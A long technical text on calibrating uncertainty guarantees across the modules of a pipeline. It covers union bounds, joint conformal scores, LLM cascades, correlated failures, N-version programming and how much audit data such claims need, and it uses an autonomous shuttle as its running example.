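The shuttle's planner relies on three modules at each of 60 steps, so the soundness lemma requires 180 sets to contain their true values. If the engineers calibrate every set separately and divide a 5% limit per crossing equally among the sets, each set gets a miscoverage level of 0.05/180, or 1/3600. This takes at least 3,599 calibration crossings, about three times as many as for one module. If they first reduce each module's 60 errors to one joint score, they divide the 5% by three instead. Each module then gets a miscoverage level of 1/60, and 59 crossings are enough.

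### Unequal shares

The union bound only requires the modules' levels to sum to the total, so they can differ. Suppose the localiser's errors are nearly constant, so that reducing its level from 1.67% to 0.5% hardly changes its radius. The engineers can then give the detector and the trajectory predictor 2.25% each, which lets them use smaller regions. The localiser now needs at least 199 crossings, while the other two need at least 44 each.

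*TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) automated the choice of how to split α between the two stages of a question-answering system. A retriever finds passages that may be relevant, and a language model answers the question from them. The method looked for the split that gave the smallest answer sets using Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide what to try next. The full method produced sets 16.2% smaller on average than an ablated version.

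Li and colleagues chose the split on 300 questions and calibrated on 300 others. The experiments used only questions for which the retriever ranked the relevant passage in its top 20 and the model gave a correct answer within 30 attempts. The measured coverage therefore excludes questions the pipeline could not answer, much as a box margin calibrated on detected pedestrians excludes those the detector missed.

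### Multiplying instead of adding

Engineers sometimes multiply coverages instead of adding miscoverages. Three modules that each cover a whole crossing with probability 95% would then have a joint coverage of 0.95³, or 85.7%. Let A₁, A₂ and A₃ be the events that the detector, the trajectory predictor and the localiser have no miss in a crossing. The correct product is

P(A₁ and A₂ and A₃) = P(A₁) · P(A₂ | A₁) · P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂).

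Calibrating the trajectory predictor gives a lower bound on P(A₂), but the product uses P(A₂ | A₁), the predictor's coverage in crossings where the detector succeeds. If all of the predictor's misses fall in those crossings, this is 90/95, or 94.7%. If the localiser's misses then all fall in crossings where the other two succeed, its conditional coverage is 85/90. Multiplying these by the detector's 95% coverage gives 85%, the same as the union bound.

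The engineers can obtain the conditional guarantees by calibrating in sequence. They fix the detector's radius on one set of crossings, run the detector on a second set, and calibrate the trajectory predictor only on the crossings in that second set where the detector had no miss. They then calibrate the localiser on the crossings in a third set where both other modules succeeded. This gains very little, since for a joint coverage of 95% each module may miss in 1.70% of crossings instead of 1.67%.

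### One score for the whole pipeline

The joint score that Cleaveland and colleagues used for time steps also works across modules. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) applies it to chains of language-processing models. Kotte proves that one shared threshold, calibrated on the largest of the stages' scores, covers all stages together with probability at least 1 − α. If no scores are tied, the probability is at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1), whatever the dependence between stages.

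For the shuttle, the joint score is the largest of 180 weighted errors, and 19 crossings are enough to give a finite threshold at 5% miscoverage. Without the weights, a localiser that is typically wrong by five centimetres would get the same radius as a trajectory predictor that is typically wrong by a metre. As before, the engineers have to set the weights on separate data.

Calibrating the three modules together takes fewer crossings than calibrating them separately, but each of the 19 crossings needs true values for all three modules. With separate calibration, each supplier can use its own recordings. Replacing any one module also changes the distribution of the maximum, so the engineers must then recalibrate all three together. If they kept the raw sensor data, they can run the new module on the old recordings, as long as the new module would not have made the shuttle drive differently.

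Kotte tested the method on a pipeline that finds names in news sentences, links each name to an entry in a knowledge base, and assigns it one of 18 types. The target coverage was 90%, with 1,000 sentences for calibration and 500 for testing. The joint score covered all three stages in 96.4% of test sentences. Splitting α equally among the stages covered all three in 93.4%, and calibrating each stage separately at 90% covered all three in 86.5%. The average set size was the same for all three methods.

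Kotte presents the higher coverage as an advantage, but a joint score's coverage should be close to its target and below the union bound. The measured 96.4% is far above the theorem's upper limit here, 90.1%. Tied scores are a likely explanation, since the coverage was also 96.4% when the target was 95%. The joint score's advantage over equal shares also depends on the amount of data. With 200 calibration sentences, equal shares covered 96.4% and the joint score 93.4%.

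At a target of 80%, the joint score covered only 76.6%, while equal shares covered 88.7%. Kotte attributes the joint score's shortfall to the looser thresholds at high α, but the theorem holds at every α. A shortfall of this size in a single batch of 500 sentences could be due to chance, or the test sentences may have been harder than the calibration sentences. The name finder alone, calibrated to 90%, covered 86.0% of the test sentences, but 90.2% on average when Kotte shuffled the two sets together. Nearly all of the shortfall under separate calibration therefore arose in the first stage, so the experiment is weak evidence that errors build up across stages.

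The definition of "covered" is a bigger problem. As Kotte defines them, the scores depend only on the models' own top answers. The name finder's score is one minus the probability of its predicted tag at its least certain word. The linking score uses the top-ranked entry, and the typing score uses the highest-scoring type. A sentence therefore counts as covered when all three models are confident, whether or not they are right. A pipeline that was confidently wrong about every sentence would have 100% coverage.

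If the experiments used these definitions, the 96.4% is the share of sentences that the pipeline accepted, and so is the 100% coverage that Kotte reports after moving the thresholds from news to Twitter and Wikipedia text. Kotte acknowledges in an appendix that the method calibrates how often the output falls inside an "acceptance event" and does not make an incorrect pipeline correct. Coverage in the usual sense would require scores that use the probabilities of the true tag, entry and type. This problem doesn't affect the theorem or the shuttle's scores, which measure distances from true positions.

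### What separate calibration costs

Calibrating each module separately makes its sets larger than necessary, and the excess can grow from one stage of a pipeline to the next. *ConRAD* (Horchidan, Zeiher and colleagues, 2026) measured this on knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between entities. A query might follow three links, from a type of heart problem to biological pathways, then to proteins, then to drugs. Many true links are missing from such a database, so a neural network scores possible links, and each step keeps all candidates that score above a threshold.

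Horchidan and colleagues first divided the permitted loss, the share of true answers that may be missing from the result, equally among the three steps. With a target of finding 90% of true answers, the system found 97.6%, but only 23% of the answers it returned were correct. With a target of 50%, it found 66%. Each step starts from every candidate the previous step kept, including the wrong ones, so loose thresholds early on leave the later steps with many more wrong candidates. The equivalent for the shuttle would be regions so large that the planner has no safe action left.

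Their alternative sets all thresholds with a single number η between 0 and 1. The threshold for step j is the η^γⱼ quantile of that step's scores, where the exponent γⱼ determines how strict the step is relative to the others. Using quantiles puts scores from different steps on a common scale, much like the weights in a joint score. Raising η raises every threshold, which can only remove answers, so the loss never falls, as conformal risk control requires. The system then uses the largest η that keeps the corrected average loss within the limit.

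With joint calibration, up to 96% of the answers to three-step queries were correct. Part of this improvement may come from another component, which looks up recorded links before the network predicts missing ones. In the worst setting, the share of true answers found was 4.6 percentage points below the target. The guarantee applies to an average, and with 500 test queries, a gap this large in one of many settings is unsurprising.

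Horchidan and colleagues also replaced the neural network with a less accurate version and recalibrated. The share of true answers found never fell more than 1.7 percentage points below the target, but the best share of correct answers on three-step queries fell from 93% to 70%. Recalibrating required queries with known complete answers, which are hard to obtain when the database is incomplete.

### Failures that exclude one another

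When no two events can happen together, the probability that any of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to chains of language models ordered from cheap to expensive. Each model answers a question if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes it to the next model. At most one model's answer is accepted, so the probability of accepting a wrong answer is the sum, over the models, of the probability that the model's answer is accepted and wrong.

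A contribution counts errors as a share of all questions. If a model accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two of them wrong, its error rate is 20%, but it contributes only 2 percentage points. Sun and colleagues divide the total limit α into limits α_k for the models, using one of eight rules based on cost, the number of questions that reach each model, and its error rate. They fix the limits and thresholds first, then run the whole cascade on a fresh set of n_k questions for each model. If m_k of these questions receive a wrong answer that model k accepted, the model passes when

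(m_k + 1) / (n_k + 1) ≤ α_k.

The cascade goes into service only if every model passes. Otherwise a fallback chosen in advance takes over.

The proof pools the n_k test questions with one new question. If the model passes when any one of these n_k + 1 questions is left out and counted as an error, then at most a fraction α_k of them are errors. Since the new question is equally likely to be any of them, the probability that the model passes and then makes an accepted error on the new question is at most α_k. Adding these probabilities across modules gives at most α.

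This bounds the joint probability that a cascade passes the test and then makes an error. Among cascades that pass, the error rate can be as high as α divided by the probability of passing. The test for each model is also lenient. With 318 questions and a limit of 26.3%, a model whose true contribution equals the limit passes about 44% of the time. An engineer who wants confidence in the specific cascade being used needs a stricter binomial test.

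The experiments used three models, with 3, 9 and 14 billion parameters, and a total limit of 45%. The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues), with 300 test questions each. Costs are relative to those of a simpler method that routes questions by confidence.

| | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
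| Cascade: wrong answers accepted | 16.7% | 23.7% | 35.0% |
| Cascade: final accuracy | 83.3% | 75.3% | 65.0% |
| Cascade: relative cost | 1.29 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Middle model alone: accuracy | 85.0% | 86.7% | 69.3% |
| Middle model alone: relative cost | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Smallest total limit at which the cascade passed | 35% | 30% | 40% |

A limit of 45% would allow wrong accepted answers on nearly half of the questions, and even the smallest limits that passed are far too high for a safety case. Sun and colleagues also note that the guarantee does not cover a limit chosen after seeing which ones pass. The middle model alone was cheaper and more accurate than the cascade on all three benchmarks. The cascade with separate limits accepted only four to six fewer wrong answers out of 300 questions than a cascade with just a total limit.

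On MMLU, the test questions do not seem to come from the same population as the certification questions. The three models' corrected contributions added up to 40.6% in certification, but the cascade accepted wrong answers to only 16.7% of test questions. The two figures agree closely on the other two benchmarks. The proof assumes that the test and certification questions come from the same population, although the mismatch here made the test result look better.

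Separate limits show which model is responsible when a cascade fails. At a total limit of 30% on MMLU, the small model's contribution was nearly twice its limit and the middle model's was 2.6 times its limit, while the large model passed easily. But one tight limit can reject a cascade that satisfies the total. On GSM8K at a total limit of 25%, the contributions added up to only 18.2%, but the cascade failed because the large model contributed 3.12%, above its limit of 3.07%.

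The guarantee also doesn't cover wrong answers that no model accepted. If none of the three models is confident enough to meet its threshold, the cascade returns the most confident of their answers, and the loss for that question is zero even if the answer is wrong. In the tests this happened for only three GSM8K questions and none on the other benchmarks. But a cascade with very high thresholds could satisfy any limit on the loss by sending nearly every question to this fallback, so a safety case would need a loss that counts every answer the system gives.

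The shuttle's modules all run at once, so their misses can overlap. The engineers can still make the failures exclusive by assigning each failed crossing to one module, for instance the first to miss, with a fixed order for ties. Suppose that in 1,000 crossings, 40 contain a detector miss, 30 a predictor miss and 10 a localiser miss, and that the only overlap is 20 crossings in which both the detector and the predictor miss. The union bound gives 8%. If the detector misses first in all 20 shared crossings, the exclusive contributions are 4%, 1% and 1%, which add up to the true rate of 6%. This method requires true values for all modules in the same crossings, as a joint score does.

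### Upstream outputs as downstream inputs

Adding up the modules' miscoverage only works if each module's guarantee still holds inside the pipeline. Suppliers often calibrate a module on correct inputs, but in service it receives another module's predictions. Suppose the supplier calibrated the trajectory predictor on surveyed pedestrian positions. In the shuttle, the predictor estimates a pedestrian's speed from two detector outputs half a second apart. If these are wrong by 25 centimetres in opposite directions, the speed is wrong by 1 metre per second. A forecast one second ahead can then be off by 1.25 metres even if the predictor adds no error of its own, and the calibrated radius does not allow for this.

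Gong, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules*, point out that even a perfect downstream module will generally give the system a wrong answer when its input is wrong. Methods that correct only for changes in the input distribution are therefore not enough.

The simplest remedy is to calibrate the downstream module on the upstream module's actual outputs, paired with the true final answers. Such data can be expensive, and suppliers may not want to share them. Gong and colleagues instead derive a bound for the system from separate data for each module. Let x be the input, y the true intermediate value and z the true final answer. The upstream module f̂ estimates y from x, and the downstream module ĝ estimates z from y. By the triangle inequality,

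|z − ĝ(f̂(x))| ≤ |ĝ(y) − ĝ(f̂(x))| + |z − ĝ(y)|.

The first term on the right is the change in the final prediction caused by the upstream error. To measure it, the engineers need images with true positions, but no record of where the pedestrian went afterwards. The second term is the downstream module's error on correct inputs, which they can measure on recorded walking paths without images. They calibrate each term at its own share of α and add the two thresholds to get the half-width of the system's interval.

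Gong and colleagues choose the split that gives the smallest sum, but choosing it on the calibration data weakens the finite-sample guarantee. Both datasets must also match the conditions in which the shuttle operates. Gong and colleagues find the resulting intervals overly conservative, and make them less conservative by grouping similar cases and calibrating within each group.

Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling*, use a similar split to find out which stage causes the error. The downstream part is again the downstream stage's error when given the correct intermediate value, R₂ = |z − ĝ(y)|. The upstream part, ΔR₁, is the difference in size between R₂ and the whole system's error. The system's error is at most ΔR₁ + R₂, so calibrating the two parts at miscoverage levels c and d gives an interval with at least 1 − c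 − d coverage. ΔR₁ is never larger than the upstream term of Gong and colleagues, so the intervals can be narrower, but computing it requires the input, intermediate value and final answer from the same case.

To shorten the intervals further, Zhang and colleagues multiply the two thresholds by weights a and b between 0 and 1. They select the weights with Learn then Test, using a binomial test of how often the interval misses. If no pair of weights passes, the method returns no interval, which they treat as a sign that the models need retraining. An adaptive version repeats the selection on recent data. When coverage drops, it compares the recent averages of ΔR₁ and R₂ and tries to increase the weight of the larger one.

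The adaptive version was tested on used-car prices in the United States, with one model forecasting supply-chain indicators six months ahead and another predicting prices from those indicators. When prices rose sharply in 2020, the adaptive version's intervals maintained coverage better than those of adaptive conformal inference. They were also about 21% wider on average, which probably explains part of the improvement. In tests where the inputs to the whole pipeline shifted, all methods performed about equally.

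The attribution can be wrong when errors cancel. Suppose the true answer is 10, and the downstream module predicts 12 from the correct intermediate value and 8 from the upstream module's estimate. Both predictions are wrong by 2, so ΔR₁ is zero and the method attributes the whole error to the downstream stage, even though the upstream error moved the prediction by 4. An engineer deciding which of the shuttle's modules to improve should therefore also look at the upstream term of Gong and colleagues, which is 4 here.

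The interface problem also arises when the upstream module passes on a prediction set instead of a single value. A trajectory predictor calibrated on single positions has no coverage guarantee when its input is a disc of possible positions. In Li and colleagues' question-answering system, the retriever outputs a set of passages chosen to contain the relevant one with probability at least 1 − α_Ret. The language model then produces an answer set for each passage, and the system returns the union of these sets.

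Li and colleagues calibrate the answer sets only on the relevant passage, at level α_LLM. This is enough because the model processes the relevant passage unless the retriever misses it, which happens with probability at most α_Ret. The union of the answer sets therefore contains a correct answer with probability at least 1 − α_Ret − α_LLM. Irrelevant passages can add wrong answers to the union but cannot remove the correct one. This argument applies the soundness lemma to a module instead of a planner.

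The trajectory predictor could do the same by making a forecast for every pair of positions that the detector's discs allow, but the resulting region would be very large. With a radius of 0.8 metres at both moments, the position can differ from the estimate by up to 0.8 metres and the speed by up to 3.2 metres per second. The region for a forecast one second ahead would then extend about 4 metres in every direction, even before adding the predictor's own radius. Calibrating the predictor on the detector's actual outputs would usually give a much smaller region, because errors rarely reach their limits in opposite directions. The calibrated radius is valid only for this detector, so every update to the detector requires recalibrating the predictor as well.

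## Errors that occur together

The union bound is exact only if no two errors fall in the same crossing. The more often errors coincide, the further the bound lies above the true risk. Whether coincidence lowers or raises the risk depends on how the system fails. The shuttle's detector, trajectory predictor and localiser form a series system, in which a single miss is enough to break the soundness lemma. In a redundant system, such as one with two separate emergency-braking units, several channels do the same job and the system fails only if all of them fail.

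Suppose that each of two channels fails in 1 of 1,000 crossings and that their failures have a correlation ρ of 0.3. This is the ordinary correlation between two variables that equal 1 when their channel fails and 0 otherwise. The probability that both channels fail in the same crossing is then

p² + ρp(1 − p) = 0.000001 + 0.3 × 0.000999 ≈ 0.0003.

| Per million crossings | Independent failures | Correlation 0.3 | Failures always together |
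|---|---|---|---|
| Both channels fail | 1 | 301 | 1,000 |
| At least one channel fails | 1,999 | 1,699 | 1,000 |

The correlation lowers the risk of the series system by 15% and multiplies the risk of the redundant system by 300.

An engineer who has no data on joint failures can use the union bound for the series system. The bound here, 2,000 per million, is at most twice the true rate, because the system fails at least as often as its worst channel. For the redundant system, multiplying the two failure rates gives 1 per million, but the true rate could be 1,000. Without joint data, the engineer can only claim that the pair fails no more often than its better channel would alone, which is the same claim they could make without the backup.

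Few real systems are purely one kind or the other. A planner can often avoid a hazard when the detector misses a pedestrian, if the trajectory predictor's region still contains the pedestrian. Correlation leaves the expected number of misses unchanged but concentrates them in fewer crossings, where the modules can no longer compensate for each other. The 15% reduction is therefore in the number of crossings with at least one miss, and the number of hazards may not fall with it.

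### Overlaps between three or more modules

Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, works out what engineers can claim about a chain of modules that they cannot recalibrate together, for instance because each supplier shares only a record of which cases failed. (If they have every module's scores on the same cases, Li recommends a joint score such as Kotte's.) Let p₁ and p₂ be the failure probabilities of two modules and q₁₂ the probability that both fail in the same run. Then

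P(at least one failure) = p₁ + p₂ − q₁₂,

where q₁₂ = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

This is exact, because the sum p₁ + p₂ counts every run with two failures twice.

With three or more modules, subtracting every pairwise overlap from the sum of the failure probabilities gives a lower bound on the risk. For three modules, the full formula also adds back the probability that all three fail. Suppose they always fail together, in 2% of runs. The probabilities add up to 6%, and so do the overlaps, so without the added term the formula gives zero, although the true risk is 2%. For a chain with a total limit of 10%, equal shares and a correlation of 0.3 between every two modules, Li calculates that the lower bound reaches zero at eight modules.

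A valid upper bound subtracts only some of the overlaps. Hunter published it in 1976, and the proof takes four steps:

1. Link the K modules so that exactly one path connects any two of them. This network is called a spanning tree, and it has K − 1 links.
2. Choose a starting module and list the others in order of their distance from it along the links. Every later module then has a link to one earlier module, its parent.
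3. Sort the runs with a failure by the first module in the list that fails. The groups don't overlap, so the risk is the sum, over all modules, of the probability that the module fails and no earlier one does.
4. If no earlier module fails, the parent doesn't fail either. For module k, the term in the sum is therefore at most the probability that k fails and its parent doesn't, which is p_k minus the overlap of k with its parent.

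Adding these terms gives

P(at least one failure) ≤ (sum of all p_k) − (sum of q_ij over the K − 1 links).

In the earlier example of 1,000 crossings, the union bound allowed 80 failed crossings. A tree that links the detector and the predictor subtracts the 20 crossings where both fail, which gives the true number, 60. The engineers may choose the tree with the largest overlaps after seeing the audit data, as long as their confidence limits hold for all pairs at once.

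Even perfect knowledge of every pair doesn't determine the risk of three modules. Li constructs two systems in which each module fails half the time and any two modules fail together 27% of the time:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| No module fails | 27% | 4% |
| Exactly one fails | 0% | 69% |
| Exactly two fail | 69% | 0% |
| All three fail | 4% | 27% |
| **At least one fails** | **73%** | **96%** |

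Independent modules would have at least one failure 87.5% of the time. System B exceeds this even though every pair of its modules has a positive correlation of 0.08. With two modules, a positive correlation always makes a series system less likely to fail than it would be if the modules were independent. With three or more, that conclusion requires a stronger condition called association, which pairwise data cannot confirm. System B is also the worse of the two as a redundant system, because all three modules fail in 27% of its runs. With the pairwise figures fixed, each additional triple failure raises the risk for the series system and the redundant system by the same amount.

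Examples with modules that fail half the time make the gap look larger than it usually is. If three modules each fail in 2% of runs and every pair fails together in 0.5%, the probability of at least one failure lies between 4.5% and 5.0%, the upper end being the spanning-tree bound. Pairwise data therefore nearly determine the failure probability of a series system, which fails if any module fails. The probability that all three fail can be anything from zero to 0.5%, so for a redundant system, the same data don't show whether the third channel catches every joint failure of the other two or none of them.

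### An audit of a security agent

Li's experiment uses a two-step agent that monitors network traffic. A language model first classifies a traffic record as normal or as one of four types of attack. It then picks the attack's variant from a list of four. Each step outputs a conformal prediction set with α = 0.05, so by the union bound, the probability of at least one miss is at most 10%. Li tested six open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on denial-of-service attacks from one dataset and probes (scans for weak points) from another.

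| | Denial-of-service attacks (CIC-IDS-2018) | Probes (RT-IoT2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the steps' misses, by model | −0.04 to 0.05 | 0.15 to 0.78 |
| Average correlation | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Sum of the two steps' miss rates | 10.1% | 6.8% |
| Runs with at least one miss | 9.8% | 4.8% |

Li compared two ways of certifying the agent from audit data. The first counts the runs with at least one miss and computes a 95% upper confidence limit, which averaged 8.6%, or 13.7% below the union bound. The second, for cases where nobody can see both steps' results in full, computes separate limits for the two miss rates and for their overlap. The limits on the miss rates added up to 10.6%, which is above the union bound. Subtracting the 0.7 percentage points of overlap provable from the audit brought the total to 9.9%, only 0.6% below the union bound.

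The true rate of runs with a miss averaged 7.3%, so the joint audit had 2.7 points to gain over the union bound of 10%. By the table's figures, less than half of that gap, about 1.1 points, arises because misses coincided. The other 1.6 points or so arise because the steps missed less often than their 5% limits allow. The joint audit's limit fell below 10% for all six models on probes but for only one of the six on denial-of-service attacks.

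In this experiment, more than 99.9% of the prediction sets contained one label or none, and nearly every miss was an empty set. Software that treats an empty set as an alarm would have caught these misses. The correlations therefore mostly measure how often both steps lacked confidence in the same record, not how often both gave a confident wrong answer.

An earlier version of the experiment had produced an average correlation of 0.78 across the models and datasets. In that version, the second step's label was simply a new name for the first step's category, in all 20,958 audited cases. Li proves that nested labels force such a result. Suppose one module's set covers broad classes such as "pedestrian", another's covers narrow ones such as "child", and the broad set always includes the class of every narrow label. A miss by the broad module then always implies a miss by the narrow one. If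 they miss in 2% and 5% of cases, the correlation is

√[ (0.02 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.98) ] = 0.62,

whatever the models have learned. The overlap is real, and subtracting it is valid for that pipeline. But it provides no evidence about a pipeline whose second module does separate work.

To find the source of the remaining correlation, Li had different models carry out the two steps on the same records. On probes, the correlation was 0.51 whether one model did both steps or a different model did each. Shuffling the records between the steps reduced it to 0.01. Some records are apparently difficult for every model, so replacing one step's model with another supplier's would not have stopped the errors from occurring together.

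Changes in conditions can produce far stronger dependence than these figures show. When Li calibrated the first step on one dataset and ran it on the other, its prediction sets missed the right answer on all 2,000 test records, for every model and in both directions. One model still ranked the right answer first for 78% of them, but with less confidence than the calibrated threshold required. An audit under stable conditions cannot measure this kind of common cause. The study also tests only two steps, so the spanning-tree bound for three or more modules still has not been tested on a real pipeline.

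### Difficulty shared by independent designs

Programs written by separate teams can fail together, though engineers have long hoped that separate teams would make separate mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled mathematically why this happens. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the model through a difficulty function θ(x). This is the probability of failure on situation x for a program chosen at random from all those that developers might have written for the task.

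Two teams that work without any contact produce two independent draws. For a given situation x, the probability that both programs fail is therefore θ(x)². In service, the situation is random too, so the probability of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all situations:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance adds to this probability, and it is zero only if all situations are equally difficult. When one program fails, the situation is probably hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail too.

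A little variation in difficulty is enough to produce the correlation in the opening example. Suppose one crossing in 300 takes place in dense fog, each channel fails in 30% of those crossings, independently of the other, and neither fails otherwise. Each channel then fails in 1 of 1,000 crossings overall. Both fail in 9% of foggy crossings, or 3 in 10,000 of all crossings. The correlation between their failures is 0.3 even though neither channel influences the other.

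In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller extended the model to channels built by different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The joint failure probability becomes

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance can be negative, so two methods with opposite weaknesses could in principle do better than independent channels. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming this for a real system at present.

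The same formula describes redundant sensors, if θ is the probability that a sensor misses a pedestrian in given conditions. The miss rates below are invented to show the effect:

| Conditions | Share of crossings | Camera misses | Laser scanner misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Low sun | 3% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Dense fog | 2% | 10% | 10% |

The camera misses in 0.60% of crossings and the laser scanner in 0.30%. If the misses were independent, both would miss in about 18 crossings per million. With these figures, they both miss in 204 per million, and fog accounts for 200 of those. Two cameras whose misses are independent in any given conditions would both miss in 501 per million. Adding a different type of sensor removes the joint misses caused by low sun, but not those caused by fog or by a parked van hiding the pedestrian.

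Using sensors based on different physical principles does not guarantee that their software will fail independently. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the usual argument for such sensors concerns physical failures, and that the designers of both processing channels may still find the same situations difficult. In the shuttle, the networks that process the camera and laser scanner data may both have been trained on too few examples of wheelchair users.

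Using diverse methods can make a system worse. If method B has very different weaknesses from method A but produces much less reliable programs, a pair with one program from each can fail more often than a pair from A alone. In systems that follow the majority of three channels, three different methods can do worse than one method used three times, even if all three produce equally reliable programs.

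### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the best-known test of independence. Knight and Leveson gave students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work. They accepted each of the 27 programs only after it passed 200 test cases, then ran it on one million more. A separately developed program, which had already passed several million tests, supplied the correct answers.

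Twenty-three of the programs were correct in more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed in 1,255 tests, and in two of those tests, eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed in only about 126 tests, a figure calculated from the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report.

The failures of some programs were much more strongly dependent than the averages suggest. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 tests, and program 20, from California, failed 936. Program 20 failed every test that program 8 failed, so adding it as a backup for program 8 would have prevented none of those failures. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3.

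Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Both mistakes concern the mathematics of the problem, so using separate offices and different computers did not prevent them.

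Littlewood and colleagues report that systems that used the majority output of three of these programs were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as a single program. However, some of these systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

The programs in the experiment were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees, and Knight and Leveson themselves confine the result to this application. Proponents of building several versions criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The objections are relevant to how large the effect would be in industry. Even the possibility that the result could recur is a problem for a safety case, which would have to rule it out.

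### Shared errors among language models

Language models have made additional versions of a program easier to produce, and developers have started to experiment again with writing many programs from one specification, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Others ask several models the same question and take the majority answer. How well either practice works depends on how often the models make the same mistake.

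Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards:

| | HELM | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average over pairs | 60% | 42% |
| Same wrong answer, random choice | 33% | 13% |

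Pairs from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. The errors of more accurate models were also more alike, even after accounting for company and architecture.

The share of joint failures in which two models give the same wrong answer determines how many of those failures a comparison of their answers would reveal. A calculation for redundant channels needs a different quantity, the probability that both models fail. If both models are wrong on 5% of questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the system accepts a wrong answer on 3% of questions and detects a disagreement on another 2%.

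Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the result. If the key is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong, which would make accurate models look more alike in their errors. The same caution applies to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If errors were independent, all 37 models would have missed only about three of the same questions, even with each model wrong 80% of the time. Some of the 160 may have faulty keys and others may be very hard, but in either case the errors are far from independent.

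The pattern persists in newer work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote can't identify which model is right. Correlated errors are not the only reason the vote did worse than the best model, because the weaker models also lower its accuracy. Still, if 15 models were each right on 80% of the questions and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

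### How much joint data a claim needs

An audit can prove that two modules' failures overlap only if it contains at least one joint failure. Li shows that this takes n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − q) runs, where q is the true probability of a joint failure and β is the permitted chance of seeing none. Patel and Jung use the same formula for error-free tests. For the two channels that fail together in 3 of 10,000 crossings, a 95% chance of seeing a joint failure requires about 10,000 crossings. Li also proves that any method with a 5% limit on false claims needs at least 7,700 crossings, so a better method would not help much.

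In a series system, one joint failure proves only a tiny overlap between component failures, and engineers usually want to show that the total risk is below a target. The amount of data they need for this grows as 1/γ², where γ is the distance between the true risk and the target. If the target is 5% per crossing and the true risk is 4%, Li's formula gives about 60,000 crossings for a 95% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the risk is below the target. The formula uses Hoeffding's inequality, whereas an ordinary binomial calculation gives roughly 5,000. In Li's experiment, audits of 397 denial-of-service records and 109 probes produced an average limit of 12.4%, which was worse than the union bound. The 13.7% gain appeared only after Li enlarged the audits to 3,500 and 1,376.

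Knight and Leveson could reject independence with a million tests, but no finite number of tests can prove that a correlation is exactly zero. The engineers can only show that joint failures are rare enough. To claim with 95% confidence that two channels fail together no more than once in a million crossings, they would need about three million crossings without a joint failure.

Littlewood and colleagues give the corresponding figures for testing a complete safety system at 99% confidence. A limit of one failure in 1,000 demands requires about 4,600 demands without a failure. A limit of one in 10,000 requires 46,000, a test that the developers of the protection system for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor completed, and one in a million would require 4.6 million. Two separate tests of 4,600 demands would support a limit of one in 1,000 for each channel, but multiplying these limits to get one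 in a million assumes that the channels fail independently. The separate tests cannot support that assumption because they contain no information about joint failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption at the reliability that life-critical software needs, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace experiments.

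Engineers who know which conditions cause joint failures need less data if they test in those conditions. In the invented sensor example, both sensors miss in 204 of a million crossings, so the engineers would need about 15,000 ordinary crossings for a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint miss. In dense fog, both miss in 1% of crossings, so 299 foggy crossings would be enough. To calculate an overall rate, the engineers also have to know how often the shuttle drives in fog. They must still test the remaining conditions, because tests chosen for fog won't reveal a common cause that nobody has thought of.

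## Calibrating on the system's own failures

To add up module errors, engineers must know how often the errors coincide and which ones the planner can tolerate. They don't need to know either if they calibrate on whole crossings, because the outcome of a crossing already reflects every module, the planner and any dependence between them.

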